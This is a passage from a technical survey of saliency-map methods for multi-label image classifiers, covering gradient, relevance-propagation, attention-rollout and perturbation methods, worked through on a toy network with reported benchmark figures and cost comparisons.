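SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues got good results when the standard deviation of the noise was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They also compared how well methods separate two objects in one photograph, by rescaling the maps for both classes and subtracting one from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects best, but they judged this by eye.

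Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, did worst on this test. Its maps have sharp outlines, but Sarpong and Commey report that they look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, so a user who sees a crisp horse in such a map learns little about how the network predicts the label "horse".

Sarpong and Commey also show that if SmoothGrad averages maps that keep their signs, the result is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose logit is the mean of the original logit over noisy versions of the image. Averaging absolute values breaks this equivalence. In both cases, the map no longer describes only the original network at the original image.

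Smoother maps are also more stable, though not necessarily more concentrated on the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images with outlined objects. On a ResNet-50, SmoothGrad reduced the map's sensitivity to small changes in the image from 0.77 to 0.24, but the share of map values inside the object's outline rose only from 44% to 46%. On a vision transformer, that share rose from 30% to 40%.

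### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues address saturation by following the gradient over a whole range of images. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′, an image that stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line to the real image x. For each pixel it averages the gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_c(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

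In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying that by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score.

This is a case of completeness, the property that the values of all pixels add up to z_c(x) − z_c(x′). Each small step along the path changes the logit by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the step. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in the logit, divided among the pixels. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the values. Without it, a value of 3 in a map could not be read as 3 units of change in the logit.

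Software replaces the integral with a sum over intermediate images. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient computations at 20 to 300. By completeness, the pixels' importance values should add up to nearly the difference between the two logits, and if they do not, the sum has too few steps.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with both inputs at 0 in the baseline and at 1 and 3 in the image. Along the straight line from baseline to image, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the whole score of 1. Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which the inputs could change, assign 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is partly subjective.

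The straight line also passes through images that may be unlike any in the network's training data. With a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey describe alternatives such as Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it. Changing the path between the same two endpoints doesn't change the total, but it can change how the total is divided among the pixels.

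### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, and suggest a black image for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels are themselves features. A pixel equal to the baseline has x_i − x′_i = 0, so it receives no importance even if the network relies on it. On a chest X-ray, where air looks dark, a black baseline would give little importance to the pocket of air that marks a collapsed lung. Common alternatives are the average training image, a blurred copy of the image, and an average over many baselines drawn from the training images.

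One baseline rarely suits every label. Suppose the baseline image produces no response in either channel of the toy network. The logits then equal the biases, and the sigmoid scores are 0.27 for horse, 0.50 for person and 0.08 for dog. Only the dog score is near zero. The map for "person" would explain a change from undecided to present, and the map for "dog" would explain a small change between two low scores.

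Changing the baseline can remove leakage. With an empty scene as the baseline, the horse logit rises from −1 to 3. Of this rise of 4, the horse's position receives 3 and the person's position receives 1. If the baseline is instead the same photograph with only the horse removed, the horse logit starts at 0, and the whole rise of 3 goes to the horse's position. The person receives nothing because the person appears in both images. The network is the same in both cases and both maps satisfy completeness, so the difference between the maps comes only from the baseline.

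### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the logit without a baseline image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for classifiers whose output counts as "present" above 0, which is how a sigmoid classifier with a threshold of 0.5 treats each logit. Positive relevance is evidence that the label is present, and negative relevance is evidence that it is absent. The basic procedure is:

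1. Run the image through the network and store the response of every unit.
2. Choose one label. Give its output a relevance equal to its logit, and give the outputs of all other labels a relevance of 0.
3. Divide the relevance R_j of each unit j among its inputs. Input i has activation a_i and weight w_ij, so it added a_i · w_ij to the unit, and it receives the same proportion of the relevance:

   R_(i←j) = (a_i · w_ij / Σ_k a_k · w_kj) · R_j

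4. Add up everything that each unit receives from the units it feeds.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

The proportions for each unit add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property Bach and colleagues call conservation. Stopping the procedure early gives the relevance of channels instead of pixels. Later work on concept relevance propagation uses these channel scores to study learned features.

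For the horse label in the toy network, the relevance to share is 4, which is the logit of 3 minus its bias of −1. Channel 1 added 3 × 1 = 3 to the logit and channel 2 added 1 × 1 = 1, so each channel receives the amount it added. Each channel responds at only one position, so the 3 goes to the horse at top left and the 1 to the person at bottom right. The result equals the HiResCAM map. In a real network, the relevance would continue through the earlier layers to the pixels.

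Step 2 makes the map specific to a label. If the person output also kept its relevance of 2, its shares of −1 and 3 would be added to those of the horse label. The combined map would show 2 on the horse and 4 on the person, which explains neither label.

Implementations can also differ in whether the denominator includes the bias, as it does in the formula of Bach and colleagues. With the bias included, the full horse logit of 3 is divided by 3, and the channels again receive 3 and 1, so their total exceeds the starting relevance by the size of the bias. Leaving the bias out gives them 2.25 and 0.75 instead. For horse, this only rescales the map, but for dog it reverses the sign. Channel 1, which adds 0.5 to the dog logit, would receive the entire logit of −2 and look like evidence against a dog, the same error that negative logits cause in Ablation-CAM.

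### The epsilon rule and its alternatives

Dividing by the sum of the inputs causes trouble when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs add 5 and −4.99 to a unit with a relevance of 1, their sum is 0.01 and they receive 500 and −499. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

R_(i←j) = a_i · w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Here z_j is the sum of the inputs to unit j, including any bias. With ε = 1, the two inputs receive about 4.95 and −4.94. These values are moderate but add up to only 0.01, because ε has absorbed nearly all the relevance. A smaller ε preserves more of the total but is less effective at preventing very large values.

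Another rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, write it with a parameter β that controls how much negative evidence to include. The positive inputs share 1 + β times the unit's relevance, and the negative inputs share −β times it. For the person label in the toy network, the choice of rule determines what the map shows at the horse:

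| Rule | Relevance on the horse | Relevance on the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with ε close to 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| β = 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| β = 1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

All three conserve the person logit of 2. Setting β = 0 removes the horse's negative effect on "person" from the map, as ReLU does in Grad-CAM.

Binder and colleagues tested the rules by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and recording how quickly the score fell. On ImageNet and a dataset of scenes, ε = 1 did best and β = 0 worst. Their β maps generally looked smoother, so a smoother map did not mean a better ranking of pixels. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers often use different rules for different layers.

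Sarpong and Commey explain that in a ReLU network without biases, the epsilon rule with a very small ε gives the same result as Input×Gradient. LRP's maps are then just as noisy and also give no importance to pixels with a value of 0. Departing from the rule can reduce these faults, but it raises a different objection. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every input should also have the same maps. They call this property implementation invariance and argue that LRP lacks it. Sarpong and Commey dispute that LRP lacks it, at least for the standard rules on particular kinds of network.

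A small calculation suggests that the answer depends on the rule. One network computes x₁ + x₂. Another computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁), which equals x₁ + x₂ when neither input is negative. When both inputs are 1, the epsilon rule with a tiny ε gives each input a relevance of 1 in both networks. The β = 0 rule also gives 1 and 1 in the first network, but it gives 1.33 and 0.67 in the second because it leaves out the subtracted term, so the objection of Sundararajan and colleagues holds for that rule.

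### Why attention rollout ignores the label

Vision transformers appear to come with a map already made. In each layer, an attention matrix records how much each token draws from every other token. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested on language models, combines these matrices across layers. Nishankar and colleagues write it as

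R_l = ½ (A_l + I) · R_(l−1), starting from R_0 = I

A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights). The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content. The class token's row in the final matrix gives a value for each patch. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes the remaining steps for a transformer with 12 heads per layer, which are to arrange these values in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels.

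Rollout uses no logits or label weights. The labels differ only in the final linear layer, which takes the class token as input after the last attention layer, and rollout stops before that linear layer. A classifier with 80 labels therefore has the same rollout map for all 80.

The toy network can show this if one attention layer replaces its pooling step. Suppose the class token starts at (0, 0) and gives an attention weight of 0.5 each to a horse patch with values (2, 0) and a person patch with values (0, 2). It ends up with (1, 1), the same as the channel averages, so the logits are still 3, 2 and −2. Rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and the remaining 0.5 to the class token. Its map for dog therefore gives the two patches equal importance, although the person patch contributes nothing to the dog logit. Eshghi and colleagues make the general point that a token can receive high attention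 without mattering to the class.

Rollout still has legitimate uses. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends it as a close description of how information reaches the class token, while noting that it gives the same result whichever logit is highest. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses it on bird photographs because each contains a single labelled object, a justification that doesn't hold for images with more than one label.

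### Restoring the label

Gradient-weighted attention rollout makes the map depend on the label again. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the method as multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the target logit with respect to that weight, averaging over the heads, and then multiplying the resulting matrices across layers.

In the toy attention layer, the gradient of the horse logit is 6 with respect to attention on the horse patch and 2 with respect to attention on the person patch. Multiplying these by the attention weights of 0.5 gives 3 and 1. The same calculation gives −1 and 3 for person, and 0.5 and 0 for dog. Each label again has its own map, with the same contributions as in the convolutional version. They match exactly because there is only one layer and the logits are linear in its attention weights.

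Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combine such gradients with relevance from an LRP-style backward pass. They designed the method to separate classes, and criticise many earlier methods for returning nearly the same map for any class, even in images with several objects. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) gives an example with two dogs of different classes, where rollout and Grad-CAM highlight both dogs and Chefer and colleagues' method highlights only the dog of the class being explained. This one chosen example does not show how often the method succeeds in separating classes.

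AttnLRP, a more recent method by Achtibat and colleagues, stays closer to LRP by defining rules for the operations inside attention. A token's new content is a product of attention weights and value vectors, which carry the information each token passes on. According to Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two. For the horse label above, the attention weights would receive 1.5 and 0.5, and so would the value vectors. AttnLRP then uses a linear approximation to pass the attention weights' relevance back through the softmax that produced them, to the tokens whose match determined the attention. A patch can therefore receive relevance for what it contains or for directing attention elsewhere.

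On a standard vision transformer, Nishankar and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside a box around the object. It did on 93% of images for Grad-CAM, 83% for AttnLRP and 64% for rollout, which was barely above the 61% for a random point. Rollout was by far the most stable method under small changes to the image, but its maps were nearly flat. The researchers explained only the predicted class of each image, so they did not test whether any method's map changes correctly from one label to another.

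Neither rollout nor AttnLRP ran on the benchmark's six other transformers. These had no class token, and the published AttnLRP software had no specific rules for their forms of attention. The standard LRP code in Captum, a widely used software library, could not process at least one component of every network in the benchmark. Newer work, such as *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026), tries to make relevance methods more efficient.

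### One backward pass per label

Each label needs its own backward pass, because a pass starts from a single number. Starting from the sum of several logits would merge their maps, as in the combined horse and person map above. Each pass must also go through the whole network, whereas Grad-CAM's goes through only part of it.

| Method | What the values add up to | Backward work for each label |
|---|---|---|
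| Plain gradient | No fixed total | One pass |
| Input×Gradient | Logit minus bias, if the network is linear | One pass |
| SmoothGrad | No fixed total | One pass per noisy copy, often 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | Logit minus the baseline's logit | One pass per step, 20 to 300 |
| LRP | The starting relevance, apart from the effects of biases and ε | One relevance pass |
| Attention rollout | 1, including the class token's own share | None, since all labels have the same map |
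| Gradient-weighted rollout | No fixed total | One pass |

Labels can share the forward passes on noisy or intermediate images if the software stores the network's responses, but each label needs its own backward passes. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps therefore needs 150 backward passes for three reported labels and 4,000 for all 80 labels in COCO.

Nishankar and colleagues measured an average of 480 milliseconds per map for Integrated Gradients and 57 for AttnLRP. Their timings are at best a rough guide, because they also report 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad and 32 for a single plain gradient, though SmoothGrad's repeated passes should take longer.

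## Maps found by changing the image

Some methods need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, not the internal activations or gradients used by the methods described so far. They hide part of the image, run the classifier again and record how the scores change. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings these methods together in a single framework. They differ in which regions they hide, what they replace the hidden pixels with and how they turn the new scores into importance values.

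### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. The procedure, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also describes, is simple:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and store the label's score.
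2. Cover one corner with a grey square, run the classifier again and record the change in the score.
3. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat, from left to right and top to bottom.
4. Arrange the recorded changes in a grid, which forms the importance map.

A region's importance is the original score minus the score with the region covered, so a positive value means the region supported the label. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia note in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) that this takes 1 + (L/w)² runs of the classifier for an image L pixels wide and non-overlapping squares w pixels wide. With 16-pixel squares on a 224-pixel image, that is 197 runs.

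In the toy network, suppose that covering an object removes it completely, so that its channel falls to 0. The sigmoid scores are then:

| Image | Horse | Person | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Horse deleted | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Person deleted | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Both deleted | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Deleting the person lowers the horse score from 0.95 to 0.88, so the person supported the label "horse". This confirms, without looking inside the network, that the leakage in the horse's class activation map showed evidence the classifier used. A map confined to the horse would look better but would misdescribe this classifier. The drop of 0.07 seems small partly because scores near 1 change little when the logit changes. The logit falls by 1, the same value that HiResCAM assigned to the person.

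Deleting the horse raises the person score from 0.88 to 0.95, so the horse has an importance of −0.07 for "person".

Occlusion can fail when two regions carry the same evidence. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, each giving evidence of 3, and the dog logit equals the larger of the two values. Covering either dog alone leaves the logit at 3, so each gets an importance of 0, even though covering both would lower the logit to 0. The methods below therefore hide several regions at a time.

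### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the scores of many altered images. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works with any classifier. For images, it has six steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
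3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the label's score.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Select K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to 0, then fit a linear model that predicts the score from which of them are visible.
6. Use each superpixel's coefficient as its importance.

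The coefficient estimates how much the score changes when the superpixel appears. The blog post *LIME* (2016) demonstrates this with a text classifier that gave a message a score of 0.57 for "atheism". Removing two words with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 brought the score close to 0.31, which is 0.57 minus the two coefficients.

Fitting a linear model to the four versions of the toy image, weighted equally, gives coefficients for the horse label of 0.53 for the horse's region and 0.15 for the person's. The model predicts a score of 0.99 for the original image instead of 0.95 because it cannot match the sigmoid's curve.

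Ribeiro and colleagues, in their original example, explained the three highest-scoring classes of one photograph separately, with K set to 10. Google's Inception network gave the photograph scores of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. Although Inception's classes compete for probability, a multi-label explanation also requires one map for each high-scoring class.

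Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such maps help people find a fault. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had built in an obvious fault, so the result is weaker evidence that the maps help people find subtle ones.

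LIME's superpixels cannot explain every prediction. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible. The linear model may also fit poorly, although software can measure the error and report it beside the map. LIME was also slow in 2016, taking about 10 minutes to explain each Inception prediction.

### RISE

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) averages over random masks instead of fitting a model. To make a mask, it sets each cell of a small grid to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random position. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves some areas visible and dims others towards black.

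The classifier scores N masked images, and the importance of pixel i for label c is

S_c(i) = Σ_m s_c(x · m) · m(i) / (N · p)

Here m(i) is the mask's value at the pixel, and s_c is the label's confidence score. *Explaining by Removing* notes that if the masks held only ones and zeros, this would estimate the mean score of the images in which the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently because tiny, scattered changes can strongly affect the classifier, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous and require more samples.

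If each of the four positions in the toy network is visible half the time, the mean horse score is 0.92 when the horse is visible, 0.73 when the person is visible and 0.65 when an empty corner is visible. The corners receive 0.65 although they contribute nothing, because the horse or the person is often visible at the same time. A RISE value is therefore meaningful only relative to the rest of the map. In the person map, the person receives 0.92, the empty corners 0.65 and the horse 0.57. The horse receives less than the corners because its presence lowers the person score.

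In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of two birds a score of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", though nobody was in the picture. The separate map for "person" showed the user that most of the evidence for the false label came from the bird on the left.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are image regions, and the winnings are the change in a label's score from an image with every region hidden to the original. A region's Shapley value is the change in the score when that region is revealed, averaged over every order in which the regions could be revealed.

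The score for the horse label rises from 0.27 to 0.88 if the horse appears first, and from 0.50 to 0.95 if it appears after the person. The average rise, 0.53, is the horse's Shapley value. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the person, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.68. The occlusion drops of 0.45 and 0.07 add up to only 0.52, because occlusion measures only the last step of each order. The Shapley values match the LIME coefficients above because there are only two relevant regions and all versions have equal weight.

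Shapley values also credit the two dogs that occlusion missed. Whichever dog appears first raises the logit by 3 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 1.5. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this sharing as a drawback because it can dilute the importance of regions whose evidence overlaps.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of regions, which for 50 regions means about 10¹⁵ images. KernelSHAP samples combinations and fits an additive model to the scores, much as LIME does. Other methods group the regions in a hierarchy. Danese and colleagues describe h-Shap, which splits the image into quarters, tests all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quarters, and then splits only the relevant quarters again. PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT estimate Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped regions.

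Danese and colleagues compared these methods on two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs from four different classes, which resemble multi-label images. They made a map for each class and measured the share of positive importance that fell in the correct quarter. A uniform map would score 0.25. KernelSHAP scored 0.85, ShapBPT 0.84, h-Shap 0.80, PartitionSHAP 0.75, occlusion 0.66, LIME 0.63 and RISE 0.28.

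RISE probably scores low more because of the raised background described above than because it fails to find the right object. In the toy horse map, the horse is the brightest region but receives only 31% of the total importance. On photographs of industrial defects, Danese and colleagues found that RISE ranked defective pixels well above those around them, with an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 2% of the importance fell inside the box around the defect. Subtracting the background value before displaying a RISE map would avoid much of this problem.

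### One set of altered images for all labels

Any method that chooses its masks independently of the labels can, like Score-CAM, use the same classifier runs for every label's map. In the toy table, for example, the same three altered images are enough to explain horse, person and dog.

With 5,000 masks and the 80 labels of COCO, RISE runs the classifier only 5,000 times because each run scores every label. It stores 400,000 scores and calculates 80 weighted averages, one per label. LIME can also reuse its altered images across labels, with a separate regression for each.

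This saving disappears when a method uses one label's scores to decide what to hide next, because a search for "horse" will then test different altered images from a search for "person".

### Searches for one label

Gu and colleagues search for an order in which to reveal an image's regions. They divide the image into 50 superpixels and look for a set that scores highly for the label on its own and leaves a low score when removed. A standard greedy search adds one region at a time and tests all the remaining regions at every step, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of regions.

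PhaseWin reduces this repetition. It tests every remaining region once, accepts the best and uses its gain as a reference. It then shortlists regions with similar gains, discards much weaker ones and keeps the rest for the next round. The search retests only the shortlisted regions until their gains become too small, then starts a new round.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the CLIP ViT-L/14 model classified correctly, PhaseWin needed an average of 872 runs, compared with 1,736 for greedy search and 5,000 for RISE. Gu and colleagues scored the methods by insertion, the average class score as regions appear in order of importance. PhaseWin reached 0.80, greedy search 0.82 and RISE 0.64. On deletion, where regions disappear in that order and lower is better, PhaseWin scored 0.16, greedy search 0.14 and RISE 0.32.

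These tests favour the searches because the searches optimise almost the same quantities. On a test that instead correlates map values with the effect of hiding random patches, the plain gradient scored 0.188 and PhaseWin 0.172.

PhaseWin must search again for each label, so at these averages RISE needs fewer runs for six or more labels. For all 80 COCO labels, PhaseWin would need about 70,000 runs. Its theoretical guarantees assume that adding a region to the selection never lowers the search objective. This assumption fails for the person label in the toy network, where adding the horse to an empty selection lowers the objective from 0.62 to 0.32.

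Danese and colleagues combine a search with random masks in Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR). For large images, WaFR first hides each square of a 4 by 4 grid in turn. It splits any square whose effect exceeds a quarter of the largest effect at that level, and repeats this down to squares of 8 pixels. It then uses 127 random masks and a regression to rank the areas it did not split.

On microscope slides of more than a billion pixels, WaFR needed a median of 176 runs. Its AUROC for ranking tumour patches above nearby tissue was 0.95, compared with 0.92 for h-Shap, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the one slide the researchers timed, WaFR used 458 runs and h-Shap used 27,968. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal responses, located the tumours better than WaFR did.

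Many of WaFR's runs do not depend on the label. For a 224-pixel image, it skips the search and uses 1,023 random masks plus the original, so the same 1,024 runs could explain every label. It also had the highest score on the grid of four photographs, at 0.91. For larger images, 144 runs could be shared across labels: the original, the first 16 squares and the 127 random masks. In tests with a single target on images up to 8,192 pixels wide, the average total was between 168 and 222 runs, of which roughly 24 to 78 were specific to the label.

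### Networks trained to produce the maps

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) do most of the computation during training. They train a second network, the Explainer, to output a mask for every label in an image in one pass. Each mask has the image's full resolution and values between 0 and 1. The classifier stays frozen, so the explanation is still post-hoc.

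During training, the masks of all the labels present in the image merge into one target mask, which takes the highest value at each pixel. The classifier then scores two versions of the image, one multiplied by the target mask and one by its inverse. The training loss has four parts:

1. BCE on the first version, so that the visible part is enough to recognise the correct labels.
2. A penalty on the second version unless the classifier is uncertain about it, so that the hidden part contains no useful evidence.
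3. Penalties that keep the masks small, but not empty for labels that are present.
4. A penalty on abrupt changes within a mask, which makes it smooth.

No one has to draw outlines, because the Explainer learns from the classifier's responses and the labels of its training images.

Merging the masks causes a problem when labels occur together. If a training image contains a horse and a person, swapping their masks leaves the target mask and the whole loss unchanged. The Explainer must learn which mask belongs to which label from other images, such as those of horses without riders. If two labels always appeared together in training, the loss could not distinguish their masks.

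Stalder and colleagues tested class-specificity by keeping only the part of an image selected by one label's mask. On PASCAL VOC images containing cats, the average cat score was 61% with the Explainer's cat mask and 6% with its dog mask. Grad-CAM gave 44% and 9%, while RISE gave 50% and 42%. The Explainer has a clear advantage here, but the images did not have to contain a dog, so the test does not measure how well the masks separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph.

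The Explainer might also learn to find objects instead of explaining the classifier. Stalder and colleagues train it with the true labels, partly so that it can explain labels that the classifier missed. They accept that in rare cases it may have learned to detect an object better than the classifier does. But when the classifier gave "bottle" a score of over 60% for an image without a bottle, the Explainer highlighted a region for that label.

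How well the masks match objects also depends on the classifier and dataset. For VGG-16 on VOC, merged masks agreed with hand-drawn outlines on 75% of pixels, compared with 71% for Grad-CAM and 66% for an empty mask. For ResNet-50 on COCO, the empty mask did best at 70%, followed by Grad-CAM at 67% and merged masks at 65%.

The Explainer took 8 seconds to explain 210 VOC images for VGG-16, compared with 11 seconds for Grad-CAM and 75 minutes for RISE. Extremal Perturbations, which optimises a mask separately for each case, took almost six hours. The Explainer has to be trained once for each classifier, which took up to 12 hours on VOC and two days on COCO.

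Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a similar network, called AHA, directly on the deletion and insertion scores. Those scores depend on the order of the regions, and sorting provides no useful gradient, so AHA replaces the sort with a smooth approximation in which a region can belong partly to several ranks.

For a ViT-B/16 transformer on ImageNet, AHA had a deletion score of 0.138 (lower is better) and an insertion score of 0.611 (higher is better), taking 0.016 seconds per map. Grad-CAM scored 0.286 and 0.498 in 0.014 seconds. TIS, a method that removes sets of tokens, had a better insertion score of 0.638 but took 1.17 seconds. Training AHA for three more steps on the image being explained improved its scores to 0.122 and 0.649 but raised the time to 0.55 seconds. AHA takes the target class as an input, so it must compute a separate map for each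 label, and a new AHA must be trained for each new classifier.

| Method | What it alters | Classifier runs for the first label | Extra classifier runs for each further label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One square at a time | 197 (16-pixel squares, 224-pixel image) | None |
| LIME | Random sets of superpixels | One per altered copy | None, if it reuses the copies |
| RISE | Random smooth masks | 5,000 in Gu and colleagues' tests | None |
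| Exact Shapley values | Every combination of n regions | 2ⁿ | None |
| PhaseWin | A growing set of superpixels | About 872 | About 872 |
| WaFR, 224-pixel image | Random sets of patches | 1,024 | None |
| Explainer | Nothing after training | None, only one Explainer pass | None |
| AHA, without further training | Nothing after training | None, only one AHA pass | None, but another AHA calculation |

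### Unnatural images

A photograph with a grey square is unlike anything in most training sets, so a change in the score may come from the square as well as from the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of an image on a plain background as a balloon. Stalder and colleagues found that their classifiers gave relatively high scores to every class for an entirely black image. In a multi-label classifier, the filler that replaces the pixels can therefore raise the scores of several labels at once.

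Blurring avoids sharp new edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. They therefore used a blurred background when adding regions and a constant colour when removing them. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes another early alternative, a patch of random pixels.

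Danese and colleagues fill gaps with the average colour of each block in a 16 by 16 grid, which preserves the broad layout of the picture. On the industrial photographs, this raised the share of importance inside the box around the defect by 0.093 compared with plain grey, and shortened the average search from 143 runs to 98. Schinagl and colleagues average their test results over black, average-colour and blurred fillers. This makes a comparison of methods less dependent on one filler, but each map still depends on the filler used to make it.

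### The choice of regions

Large regions can combine evidence that belongs to different labels. If one square covers both the horse and the person in the toy image, hiding it lowers the horse score from 0.95 to 0.27 and the person score from 0.88 to 0.50. Both maps highlight the whole square, so neither shows which object mattered. Hiding a very small region, however, may change nothing when its neighbours contain the same evidence.

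One approach is to split only the important regions, as WaFR does. Danese and colleagues tested it by placing a small target in synthetic images up to 8,192 pixels wide and checking whether the map's brightest pixel fell on the target. WaFR succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. With about the same number of runs, RISE succeeded only 25% of the time at the largest size. But they acknowledge that a search can still miss redundant evidence, since hiding one of two dogs has little effect at any level. AHA randomly varies the size and position of its regions during training so that its maps do not depend on a single grid.

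### Sampling noise

Methods that use random masks give slightly different maps on each run. The RISE formula divides by the number of masks expected to show a region, not the number that did. Suppose a label scores 0.95 whatever the mask hides, and 60 of 100 masks happen to show a region when the expected number is 50. The region receives 0.95 × 60/50 = 1.14, higher than any possible confidence score, even though the region has no effect on the label.

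When labels share masks, every map has the same error. The region in this example would look too bright in the horse, person and dog maps, and a user could mistake the pattern for leakage. Dividing by the actual number of masks that showed each region removes this error, but not the one that arises when a region happens to be visible more often alongside an important object.

Using more masks reduces both errors, but halving the typical error takes four times as many. Regression makes better use of a limited number of masks because it estimates the effects of all regions together. When Danese and colleagues removed the regression from WaFR at 224 pixels and kept only the averages, the deletion score worsened by 0.048 on both networks they tested. Repeating the calculation with a new set of masks shows which parts of a map are stable, but requires another full set of runs.

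## Tests of whether a map is true to the model

A map that highlights the background is correct if the classifier relied on the background, so faithfulness and localisation need separate tests. In the toy network, the exact map for "horse" has a value of 3 on the horse and 1 on the person. A map with 3 on the horse and 0 everywhere else would score better on localisation tests, but the exact map should score better on a faithfulness test.

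Most faithfulness tests change the image and check whether the map predicted the effect on the score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The values must predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. The paper is about text, but the conditions also make sense for images. Most image classifiers fail the second condition because they were never trained on photographs with missing pieces.

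### Randomising weights and labels

In the early years, researchers judged maps mostly by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). As Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to the Baseline*, it consists of two checks:

1. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and recompute the map after each step.
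2. Train a second network on the same images with randomly assigned labels, and compare its maps with those of the original.

If a map hardly changes in either check, it depends mainly on the image and not on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation fails the first check. Attention rollout fails when only the final layer is randomised, because it never uses that layer and so its map does not change. Both checks work directly on multi-label classifiers, one logit at a time.

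Picard and colleagues cite two later papers that examine the test itself, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) and *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). The second tries to repair the weight check. The toy network shows why a correction was necessary. If the horse weights change from (3, 1) to random values of (2, 3), the values in the exact map change to match, but its two empty corners stay at 0 because the channels still respond in the same places. The old and new maps have a correlation of 0.63, although each is exact for its own network. A method that returned new random noise each time would have a correlation near 0 and appear to do better. The checks can therefore expose a method that ignores the network, but the size of the change is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

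### Deletion and insertion curves

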